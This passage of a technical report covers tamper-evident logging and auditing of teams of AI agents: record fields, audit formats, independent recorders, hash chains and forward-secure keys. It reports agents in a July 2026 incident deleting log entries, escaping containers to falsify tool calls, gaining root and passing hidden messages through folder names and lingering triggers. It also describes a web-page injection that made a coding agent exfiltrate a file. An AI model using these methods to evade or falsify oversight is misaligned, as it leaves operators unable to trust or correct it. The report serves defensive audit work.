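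Parent hashes also give more useful information than a vector clock, because they identify the messages that the buyer itself received. A vector clock shows only that some information could have reached the buyer, perhaps through several other agents. Parent hashes provide evidence of order without relying on anyone's counter, because nobody can practically predict the hash of a text that doesn't exist yet. An entry that contains a message's hash must therefore be newer than the message.

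A parent list reported by an agent can be wrong, because the agent can copy a hash without reading the message or leave out the hash of a message it did read. The recorder should therefore build the list from the model's input. Parent lists also need the entries between two messages to show which came first. If the log has lost the planner's instruction, the hash in the buyer's entry shows that an entry is missing but not what came before it. The buyer's vector would still show that the researcher's reply came first. For most teams, the parent list is the better choice as long as backups protect the entries.

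### The planner's instruction as a full record

The table below shows a record of the planner's instruction to the buyer, the central message in the filter order. The identifiers, times and spending limit are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Value | Question with no answer if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Entry hash | 7c1e… | Which message do later entries refer to? |
| Sender | Planner, run 0612 | Which run wrote the instruction? |
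| Recipient | Buyer, run 0613 | Whom did the planner mean to instruct? |
| Content | "Order 40 of F-210 at $38." | Did the instruction mention boxes? |
| Time sent | 12 May 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | How long did anyone have to stop the order? |
| Channel | Direct message through the harness | Who else could have read it? |
| Parents | a41b… (employee's request), e902… (researcher's reply) | Had the planner received the box size when it wrote this? |
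| Versions | Planner's model, instructions and tool descriptions | Did its instructions tell the planner to leave out packaging? |
| Authority | Employee's request; purchases up to $2,000 | Was the planner allowed to order this? |
| Read by | Buyer, run 0613, model call 3, 09:14:08 UTC | Had the buyer read it before ordering? |
| Reader's input | Hashes of the buyer's instructions, the order form's description and this message | Did the buyer have the box size from any other source? |
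| Resulting call | Order form: part F-210, quantity 40; supplier's reply: 40 boxes | What did the buyer actually order? |

The last three fields don't exist when the planner sends the message, and adding them later would change the entry's hash. The recorder therefore has to write them as separate entries, each containing the hash of the original message. The hash should cover the sender and time as well as the text. Otherwise, two agents that both write "done" will produce the same hash.

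With all the fields, the log shows that the planner received the box size and left it out, and that the buyer had no other source for it. Without the parents and the reader's input, three explanations fit equally well: the researcher never gave the box size, the planner left it out, or the buyer had it and still entered the wrong number. Without the content as well, the log shows only that the planner sent the buyer something shortly before a bad order.

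### Measuring whether a log is sufficient

Nian and colleagues turn this kind of test into five dimensions of auditability. Each comes with two measures.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the log; total length of the missing ones |
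| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the log can decide; delay before a violation becomes visible |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who asked; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection on a four-step scale (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed); time needed to verify it |

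The agents took four relevant actions: the planner's question, the researcher's reply, the instruction and the filter order. The company's incomplete log lacks the reply, so its coverage is three out of four, or 75%. If reconstructing each action takes four fields, and the log has all four for the question and the instruction but only two for the order, then the recorded actions have on average (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 83%, of the fields needed.

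Each dimension has at least two measures because one alone can mislead. A log might record every tool call but omit all the arguments. A log that covers 90% of a run's phases could be missing a single step or a thousand, depending on which phase it lacks. The main measure of attribution is stricter because it counts only complete chains. If the log connects the order to the buyer and the planner but not to the employee, the order scores zero.

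The shares are harder to calculate than to define, because the total number of actions has to come from a source other than the log. METR's check of 100 board messages against the agents' transcripts is one way to estimate that total. Similarly, Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a phase of a run that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open. They also don't say what score is good enough.

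The paper reports tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry, to show that agents can produce such records with little delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. But its entries capture the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of agents that led to it, which is often the main thing an investigator wants when a team of agents is involved.

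The paper's evidence that existing agent software is poorly prepared for audits is weaker. A scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, of which 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings indicate only indirectly what the projects' logs would contain, and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the scanner, automated sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design.

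The third set of experiments tested what investigators can recover when the log is gone and only the agents' final text remains. A method called implicit execution tracing slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The order it recovered for the agents' contributions was also close to the true order, scoring 0.91–0.95 on a similarity measure.

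Attribution scores fell sharply, to 21.5–24.5%, in a test that removed all agent identifiers. Other methods scored at most 4.2%. If the score is the percentage of correct answers, random guessing among four to six agents would achieve about 21.5–24.5% too, although the other methods' scores suggest a stricter measure.

The operator also has to switch on the method before the agents write anything, and the method can't reveal who sent messages to whom or who read them. It would help most when someone has copied agents' text into a report or email without its metadata. All three tools come from the paper's own authors, who have not yet tried a complete audit of one working system.

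### Four proposed formats

An operator could design its own log entries, but a shared format would let outside investigators use the same software on logs from different companies. Four proposals cover much of what such a format would need. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a general log of agents' actions. Birkholz and colleagues define a record of a whole conversation. Emirdag adapts SCITT, an architecture in which an independent service registers signed statements. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for monitoring data, publishes *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A span is a timed record of one operation.

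None of the four is a finished standard. The first three are Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. All three are individual drafts, meaning no IETF working group has adopted them. Sharif revised the Agent Audit Trail on 19 August 2026, and Birkholz and colleagues revised theirs on 31 August. Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October, apparently without a successor.

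Competing proposals continue to appear. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) offers another way to record agents' actions through SCITT. Like Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, it is an individual draft. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session towards forming a working group, which could have brought this work together, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July.

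OpenTelemetry has more established users, but its conventions for AI are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release there.

In the comparison below, the fields for Birkholz and colleagues' format come from the February version.

| Question | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues | Emirdag | OpenTelemetry |
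|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Agent and session | Session and model; each message is only "user" or "assistant" | Agent and operator; running instance optional | The operation that called the agent |
| Who was meant to receive it? | Only when an agent delegates a task or escalates to a person or another system | No field | No field | The agent called |
| What was the text? | Hashes only | Full text, optional | Hashes; summaries optional | Off by default |
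| When did it happen? | Required | Optional for each entry | Required | Start and end of each span |
| Who read it, and when? | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| What did the model see? | Hash of the input, optional | Partly, from earlier entries | Hash of the input | Off by default |
| What tools did it call? | Tool names; hashed arguments and results | Full arguments and results | Tool names; hashed arguments and results | One span per call; contents off by default |
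| Which version was running? | Agent version; model optional | Model | Model and framework | Model |
| Under what authority? | Trust level; limits on delegated tasks optional | No field | Person represented, delegations and permissions, all optional | No field |
| What came before it? | The previous record in the session | One parent, optional | The agent's previous record; one parent, optional | One parent span; links optional |

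Sharif's format has an entry type for delegating a task but none for an ordinary message or a reply. It also allows each record only one parent, the preceding record in the same session, so it cannot show that the planner's instruction drew on both the employee's request and the researcher's reply. Agents that work in parallel need separate sessions. The delegating agent's record must point to the new session, but the format has no matching link for returned results. The format also bars raw text, so an investigator needs a second store that holds the messages.

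Birkholz and colleagues' format keeps the message text, which makes it more useful for explaining what happened. But a "user" message can come from a person or another agent, and no standard field shows which. In the buyer's record, the planner's instruction would look the same as one typed by an employee.

Emirdag's format covers authority best. It was designed for what the draft calls material actions, such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. It would record the buyer's order but probably not the researcher's reply or the planner's instruction, because neither of those had any effect outside the company. Each agent also has its own chain, with no order between the chains. Within a chain, the recorder numbers simultaneous actions in order of arrival, so they can look as if they happened one after another.

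OpenTelemetry has spans for creating or invoking an agent, running a workflow and using a tool, but none for a message between agents. A note that one agent leaves in a file for another would appear, at best, as two unrelated tool calls. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry dropped an earlier design that logged each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect. That was sensible for debugging, but it removed the separate record of each message, which an incident investigator needs most. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, notes that operators also have to opt in to recording prompts and responses.

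Kühlewind and Birkholz come closest to handling messages between agents. In their architecture, the user's software, the agents and outside services all write their own records, and every request carries a shared context with a trace identifier, references to earlier events and the identity of whoever the agent is acting for. The proposal is an outline and doesn't yet define a full set of fields. It also works only where software passes the context along, and nobody had arranged that for the July message board.

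Birkholz and colleagues' format probably needs the least extra work for an operator that has to start now, since it keeps full text and allows new fields. The operator would have to add the sender's run, the recipients, the authority, a list of parent hashes and a separate entry for each reading. It should also make timestamps compulsory and publish the names of its added fields, because otherwise an outside investigator's software won't recognise them.

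## Placing the recorder where agents cannot alter it

A good set of fields is little use if the recorder leaves messages out or writes false ones. The operator also has to choose where the recorder runs, because its location determines which messages it can capture and who can interfere with it.

### Six recording points

A log that an agent keeps itself, such as notes in a file, holds only what the agent chose to write, and the agent can usually change it later. In the July 2026 incident, some agents found logs inside their containers that they could edit or delete. METR reports that the agents correctly concluded these files were not the real record, though some tried to delete entries anyway.

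Most operators record in the harness because it handles every model input, reply and tool result, and it is the only component that can log why it refused a call or shortened a message. But it captures little of what happens after a tool call starts another program. If the buyer runs a script that places an order and also leaves a file for the researcher, the harness records the command and whatever the script prints, which may not mention the file. Agents can sometimes interfere with the recording too. Some of the July agents falsified their tool calls by breaking out of their containers and replacing part of the system that ran the calls.

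A message broker is a service that carries messages between agents. Its log has the full text of every message sent through the broker, but it can't show whether the receiving harness passed the text on to the model.

A proxy in front of the model forwards each request from the harness and each reply from the model, and keeps a copy of both. If the planner's harness removed the box size from the researcher's reply, the broker's log would contain the whole reply and the proxy's log would contain the shortened one.

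A recorder in the operating system logs the programs that run and the files they use. A network recorder logs traffic between machines. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that agents' tool calls could send out sensitive information without any sign of it in the agents' text, which makes traffic worth recording. Programs encrypt most traffic, so a network recorder usually captures only destinations, times and sizes, though these can still be revealing. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) cites studies that extracted private information from the lengths and timing of models' responses.

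The table compares what each of the six points captures and which of the four possible falsifiers (outside attacker, agent, harness and operator) can reach it.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Whatever the agent writes down | Everything else | All four |
| Harness | Model inputs and replies, tool calls and results, refusals | Most of what other programs do after a tool call starts them | Harness and operator; agents that break out of their container; attackers on the same machine |
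| Message broker | Text, sender's account and delivery time on approved channels | Other channels; whether the text reached a model | Operator; agents or attackers with administrator access; a harness that sends false messages |
| Proxy in front of the model | Every request to the model and every reply | Actions on the machine; text that scripts generate | Operator; attackers who break into the proxy; a harness that sends the model false input |
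| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Usually the contents of messages and the reasons for actions | Operator; agents, harnesses or attackers with administrator access to the machine |
| Network | Destinations, times and sizes | Encrypted text; messages that stay on one machine | Operator; attackers who control the network equipment |

The operator appears in every row of the table, so moving the recorder can't protect a log from the company that runs it. Moving the recorder can still help against agents and the harness. A recorder is independent if it runs outside the harness and beyond the agents' reach. A proxy or an operating-system recorder can be independent, but only if agents can't bypass it or gain control of the machine it runs on.

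### Recording in the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to go through it to start another program, open a file or connect to the network, so a recorder there can capture actions that the harness never logs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recorder, built with eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, safety-checked programs into a running kernel.

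AgentSight copies the agent's exchanges with its model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text, so it doesn't have to break the encryption. It also logs the processes, files and connections of the agent's program and any program it starts. Software then links an action to a model reply if the action came from one of the agent's processes, followed the reply within a fraction of a second, or used a filename, web address or command from the reply.

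In one test of AgentSight, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server while building a program. AgentSight logged 521 events, from the page visit to the outgoing connection, and merged them into 37. A second AI model identified the attack from the merged trace. A log of tool calls alone might have shown only a successful build step.

The recorder slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average, though Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without. They also used it on a team of six coding agents and found that some agents delayed one another by locking the same files. The paper gives no error rate for the connections between replies and actions. Connections based on time alone are probably the least reliable in a team, because several agents may act within the same half-second.

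For messages between agents, the most useful kernel records are often records of file use. They can show that the researcher's program wrote a shared file and that the buyer's program later opened it. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a newer eBPF recorder that tracks these links between programs and files, because one instruction to an agent can set off many operations that are missing from its application-level record. But a record that the buyer's program opened the file is weaker evidence that the message reached the model than the file's text in the model's input.

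Anyone with root access, meaning unrestricted control of a machine, can switch off a recorder in that machine's kernel, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in calling the boundaries where AgentSight records "tamper-proof". According to OpenAI, two agents independently gained root access on 9 July to the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. They could have switched off a kernel recorder inside that virtual machine. The operator should run the recorder outside the virtual machine, or at least send each entry to another machine immediately.

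### What existing records lack

The best evidence on independent recorders comes from *Hearsay*, in which Dai and colleagues examined existing agent software, tested whether readers could find problems in its records, and then built an outside record for comparison.

The audit of sixteen frameworks found none with a record that an outsider could check independently. A model read each framework's source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed with it on fifteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit. The researchers also scored the frameworks on a five-level scale. Fourteen were at the bottom level, with no lasting record or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use. The other two kept an append-only record of their own, and none had a recorder outside the framework.

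The result is fairly convincing because the two models agreed on all but one verdict. People rechecked only that verdict, and they sided with the first model. The audit also left out products without public source code, including Claude Code.

Five of the sixteen harnesses then ran fourteen programming tasks. One was SWE-agent, which dropped tool calls from its records. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records omitted 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%), across 19 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because of an unsupported argument. The other two omissions had no clear cause. Each rejection appeared in the harness's next request to the model, so a proxy would have captured both the calls and the rejections. The researchers found the gaps by comparing the records with a proxy's log.

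### Readers cannot replace a second record

Records are still useful to readers. Three AI models correctly identified the programming fault in 74–91% of runs when given a record, the output of the failing test and the final code changes, but in at most 17% when given the final code alone.

They were much worse at judging whether the record was reliable. In the test with 115 altered records, the alterations were omissions, changed passages and invented entries. The researchers refined the script that made these alterations until a model comparing both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. The results therefore apply to careful alterations.

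| Reader | Altered copies recognised | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two out of five genuine records, so its warnings would be of limited use to an investigator.

The models also overestimated what share of the passages they quoted rested on something other than the agent's own words. Their figures were 87–96%, but the researchers' rule, which traced each passage to its writer, gave 41–69%.

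A hash chain verified on 28 deliberately false records. In 14 of them, the added sentence was a false report that every test had passed. Whether Claude caught these depended on the question. It flagged all 14 when Dai and colleagues asked whether each record was faithful, but when they asked only what had happened, it quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report every time.

Claude called seven of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also called five of 13 faithful records unfaithful, so it could barely tell them apart. Newer models might do better at spotting invented text, but a reader can't recover a missing reply if nothing else in the record refers to it.

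### Comparing the records in both directions

Dai and colleagues call their independent recorder a second writer and its log a ledger. Their method has two parts, collection during the run and comparison afterwards:

1. The harness runs in a closed network whose only exit is a proxy. The proxy logs every request to the model and every reply.
2. A recorder on the machine logs every process that starts and every file that changes.
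3. The entries go into a database that accepts new rows but no edits. Separate accounts prevent the harness from adding rows in the independent recorder's name, and a hash chain with outside timestamps protects the rows already written.
4. Another program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later edit.
5. After the run, software splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of agent text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output.
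6. The software looks for each of the ledger's units in the harness's record. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
7. It then looks for each of the record's units in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness invented or changed it.

Suppose the company wants to blame the buyer for the filter order, and its harness records the planner's instruction as "Order 4 boxes of F-210". The ledger contains what the planner's model wrote, "Order 40 of F-210 at $38." Step 6 reports that the real instruction is missing from the record, and step 7 reports that the false one is missing from the ledger.

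Checking in both directions is necessary because step 6 misses a false message that the harness adds while keeping all the real ones, and step 7 misses a message that the harness deletes.

The comparison matches text and does not rely on a model's judgement. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into units, and some need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes, such as an error message. The rest of the system takes about 230 lines, and the proxy adds a median delay of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call.

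### How well the comparison worked

The researchers tested the method on several sets of records. In the table, "wrongly flagged" means unaltered records in which step 7 reported a false entry.

| Records | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 28 that the harness falsified as it wrote them | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Copies altered afterwards, from runs with DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
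| Copies altered afterwards, from GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Copies altered afterwards, from GPT-5.5 runs with two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they named beforehand, the software wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 originals.

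The test with GPT-5.5 and three harnesses is the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. The software found all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed ones and 29 of 30 omissions. To check that the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks, and the software flagged all of them.

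The same rules then worked almost as well on the other two harnesses. For one of them, the planned scoring script misread the database and found only three of eight omissions. With the database decoded properly, the software found all eight.

The method performed less well on omissions that nobody had planted. Step 6 missed four of the 19 SWE-agent records that lacked tool calls, so a clean comparison does not prove that a record is complete.

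Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that contained new text failed. The other 35 re-used genuine text from the same record, and all passed because the software checked only that the text occurred somewhere in the ledger. A stricter rule, which limits how often the same ledger text can account for entries in the record, caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

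This weakness could matter more in a team of agents. If a manager's agent replies "approved" to one purchase request, a dishonest harness could copy the reply into the record of a later purchase in the same run. Parent hashes help because they tie each approval to the request it answered.

### False results that reach the model too

A proxy can record only what the harness sends to the model. If the harness changes a tool result before sending it, the false result appears in both the harness's record and the proxy's log, so comparing them does not reveal the change.

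Dai and colleagues tested this with the code that turned failing test results into passing ones. They used it in 14 runs, 11 of which had a failing result to change. The recorder on the machine logged each test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The exit codes contradicted the false results in all 11 runs, and there were no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

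Giving the ledger to a reader was less helpful. The agents fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude correctly reported the failure when it had only the harness's record, but reported success when it also had the ledger, which repeated the false results. Two runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but they are a good reason to have software compare the records before anyone reads them.

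Exit codes would not help with the filter order. Suppose the supplier's system replies "40 boxes" and the company's harness changes this to "40 filters" before the buyer's model receives it. The program that sent the order succeeds whether or not the harness changes the reply, so its exit code is the same. An investigator would need the supplier's own record of the order.

### The provider's copies and the study's limits

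The operator controls the database, so the ledger is trustworthy only if the operator is honest. To check it against records the operator could not change, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses. Every copy matched the proxy's log byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings with either set of records.

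The provider's copies were less complete for the two harnesses that the researchers added later. It returned 426 of 584 calls (73%), though all of those matched. The researchers checked only one provider, and a company that runs a model on its own machines has no outside copy. A provider also has no record of what programs did on the operator's machines.

Another limit of the study is that the proxy can't capture the last tool result in a run, because that result never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations that the software missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was in such a result. The kernel-level record helps only partly, because it has the exit code but not the text.

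The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes, because no other recorder records where they came from. This matters mainly for teams of agents, where one agent's message often reaches another as part of a prompt. If the company's harness gave the buyer a false instruction in the planner's name, the buyer's ledger would contain it and the comparison would not flag it. To catch this, the software would have to match each message in the buyer's input to the output of the planner's model. The method should extend to this case, since the proxy can log both models, but the study did not test it.

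All the results come from coding harnesses working on fourteen short tasks, with each run limited to seven minutes. None involved a large group of agents, let alone about 1,200 working for days. The study is strong evidence that an independent recorder can expose a false record of one agent's run, but it does not show how many false alarms or missed messages there would be with a large team.

### Messages on channels nobody planned

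A broker's log is complete only for the broker's own channel, and agents can turn almost any shared service into another channel. The July message board consisted largely of the names of folders that agents created in the package service, using the access they had been given to install software packages. According to METR, they also put messages in the property fields of stored items and requested web pages with made-up names, which the service then saved. In a similar hypothetical example from OpenAI, one agent puts an answer and a question for other agents into a web address on a shared index page.

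An operator can't list every such channel in advance. But on any channel, the sending agent's model normally has to produce the message, and the message can influence another agent's model only by entering that model's input. A proxy in front of both models therefore captures the text twice, even if the operator doesn't know the channel exists. The text is usually part of a tool call in the writer's log, such as a command to create a folder, and is part of a tool result in the reader's log, such as a list of folder names.

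METR traced 100 sampled board messages through the transcripts in a similar way. A proxy would probably also have kept the stretches that container resets erased, because a reset doesn't affect copies stored outside the container.

Recording at the model has three main weaknesses. First, an agent can write a script that produces messages later. Some July agents set up automatic triggers that sent information to the board after the agents had stopped. The proxy's log would include the script but not necessarily the messages. A record of file changes and requests on the package service would fill this gap.

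Second, nothing in the log identifies a folder name as a message. Investigators have to search for text that appears in one agent's output and later in another's input, which is harder if the agents encode it. Third, an action can carry information without containing any suspicious text. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* describes how an agent's ordinary actions on websites can reveal private details. Even a complete log of those actions may not show an investigator that they were a signal.

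Most teams can sensibly start with a proxy for every model and a recorder outside the agents' machines for processes, files and requests to shared services. The harness's own record is still worth keeping because it shows why messages were shortened or refused, and the operator can compare it with the other two records.

### An acceptance test for the log

Before relying on a log, the operator should take a sample of messages it knows agents sent and check that each one is in the log. The sample has to come from a source other than the log, such as the broker, the supplier's system or test messages that the operator planted.

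If a share *p* of all messages is missing from the log, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages are all present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3% missing, the chance that a random sample of 100 messages is all present is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an operator checks 100 random messages and finds them all in the log, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all messages are missing.

| Messages checked | Missing from the log | Highest plausible share missing, at 95% confidence |
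|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

These figures assume that the messages are a random sample and that each one is equally likely to be missing, regardless of whether others are missing. Real gaps tend to cluster. SWE-agent's 37 missing calls came from 19 runs, and a container reset can erase many messages at once. A hundred messages from three runs are therefore much weaker evidence than one message from each of a hundred runs.

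Planted messages test only the channels and conditions that the tester thinks of. A tester who sent SWE-agent one valid tool call at a time would have found every call in the record. The test should include situations where records are known to fail: several calls in one reply, invalid arguments, very long messages, container resets and runs that end at a time limit. It should also include unofficial channels, such as a shared file and a folder name. The operator should report these results separately from the random sample, because deliberately difficult cases don't show how often ordinary messages go missing.

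For each message, the tester should check the full text, the sender's run and the time, and find the model input in which the recipient received it. It also helps to choose entries from the log and look for them in an outside system, because this can reveal invented messages that a search for missing ones would not find.

The operator also needs to test whether agents can tamper with the recorder or bypass it. From inside an agent's container, a tester should try to edit the log, delete an entry, add one in the recorder's name and contact the model without going through the proxy. All four attempts should fail. Dai and colleagues ran similar checks before repeating their test with falsified records. They confirmed that the harness could not contact the model directly or add entries in the independent recorder's name.

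If the test finds a missing message, the operator should fix the cause and draw a new sample, since rechecking the same messages would show only that the fix works for them. The operator should also repeat the test after any change to the harness or model, because a new model may use tools differently. With the same harness, SWE-agent's records were missing far more calls with GPT-5.5 than with Claude Sonnet 5.

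## Sealing the log so that later changes show

An operator that captures every message still has to show that nobody changed the entries afterwards. Parent hashes expose some changes. If the company edits the researcher's reply, the reply's new hash no longer matches the one in the planner's instruction. But no agent read the note the researcher saved in the shared file, so no later entry lists it as a parent, and the company could delete it without leaving a mismatch. A sealed log links all its entries, including those that no agent read.

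### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. For entry number *i* with content mᵢ, the recorder computes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ mᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, often all zeros. Each hash is an input to the next, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log. To verify the log, a checker recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

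Suppose the filter order produced five entries, and the company later changes the planner's instruction from "Order 40 of F-210 at $38" to "Order 4 boxes of F-210" so that the buyer seems at fault. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Stored hash | Hash the checker computes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee asks for 40 filters | 51d0… | 51d0… | Yes |
| 2. Planner asks for a supplier | b26f… | b26f… | Yes |
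| 3. Researcher gives the price and box size | 8e77… | 8e77… | Yes |
| 4. Planner instructs the buyer (altered) | c3a9… | 1f42… | No |
| 5. Buyer orders 40 | 06be… | d915… | No |

Verification fails at entry 4, where the change is, and at every later entry. If the company also replaces the stored hash of entry 4, entry 5 still fails. To hide the edit, the company has to recompute every hash from entry 4 onward.

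*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a chain of this kind with 500 edits, 500 swaps, 500 deletions and 500 insertions, and verification caught all 2,000. The type of mismatch can also help an investigator. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, reports the first break in the chain and whether it is a missing entry number, a wrong previous hash or an entry that doesn't match its own hash.

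These checks detect tampering by someone who changes an entry and leaves the rest of the log alone. But as Nakrani acknowledges, anyone who controls the storage can recompute the whole chain, and the new chain will pass verification. Recomputing it is quick, because it takes about as much computation as verifying it, and Nakrani's program verified 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds.

Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the company deletes entry 5, the first four entries still form a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent actions. Their chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Nakrani's chain would also have missed the deletion of a final entry, so the deletion trials probably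 never included one. This weakness matters because an attacker who has just done something wrong usually wants to remove the newest entries.

A chain also can't detect entries that were false when the recorder wrote them. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, 28 false records passed verification.

### Keys that the recorder erases

A recorder can make a chain harder to rebuild by adding a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from the data and a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute the right code, so an outsider who edits the stored file can't compute codes that match the edits. But an attacker who takes over the recorder also gets the key and can compute new codes for the entire log.

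Forward-secure logging limits this damage by changing the key after every entry and erasing the old one. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the property in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, published a complete scheme. An earlier version of their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. With A₁ as the first key, the recorder does the following for entry *i*:

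1. It computes the chain hash hᵢ.
2. It computes the code zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ) and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aᵢ).
4. It erases Aᵢ.

Suppose an attacker takes over the recorder just after entry 5. The attacker finds A₆ and can compute A₇, A₈ and so on, but computing A₄ would require reversing the hash function, which nobody can practically do. The attacker therefore can't produce a valid code for a changed entry 4. In the full scheme, the recorder also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aᵢ, so the attacker can't read the old entries either.

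An attacker who deletes entries 4 and 5 leaves a valid log of three entries, but can't add another entry or the closing record that marks a log's proper end, because either would need A₄. Verifying the entries that arrive won't reveal the deletion, but a checker can detect it by requiring a closing record or asking the recorder for a fresh entry.

KennyLoggings, a recorder that runs in the operating system's kernel, stored its codes unencrypted, so an attacker could cut the log back to an older entry and present that entry's code as the latest one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with Nitro, a later kernel recorder that keeps one running code in memory and combines it with the code of each new entry. Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running code, which an attacker can't turn back into a usable code. An auditor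 can use the saved copies to find roughly where someone changed the log.

Whoever holds the first key can compute all the later ones, and so can check or forge every code. Schneier and Kelsey give the key to a trusted machine separate from the recorder. In the dispute over the filters, neither the company nor the supplier should own that machine, because the company could use the key to forge the whole log and the supplier could use it to forge a rival version. A neutral third party could hold the key instead. Forward-secure signatures avoid the problem because anyone can check them with a public key that can't be used to forge them, but they take more computation.

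The scheme doesn't protect anything the recorder writes after the attacker takes over. If the attacker takes over between steps 2 and 4, the current entry is also unprotected.

The erasure must also leave no copies of the key. A backup or a snapshot of the recorder's virtual machine may contain an old key, and anyone who finds it can forge every entry since the copy was made. Operators should keep these keys out of snapshots and start a new log with a new key after restoring a recorder to an earlier state.

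### Merkle tree logs

A checker has to go through a hash chain in order, which is inconvenient when only one message is in dispute. To prove that the planner's instruction belongs to a long chain, the company would have to hand over every later entry, or at least the digest of each. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, uses a tree of hashes to make such proofs short. Ralph Merkle had invented hash trees decades earlier.

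The tree below holds eight entries from the filter order, the same eight events as in the comparison of clocks.

```
                          root
                 /                   \
            h(1-4)                    h(5-8)
           /      \                  /      \
      h(1-2)      h(3-4)        h(5-6)      h(7-8)
       /  \        /  \          /  \        /  \
      1    2      3    4        5    6      7    8

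1  Planner asks for a supplier      5  Planner reads the reply
2  Researcher reads the question    6  Planner instructs the buyer
3  Researcher gives the box size    7  Buyer reads the instruction
4  Researcher saves it in a file    8  Buyer places the order
```

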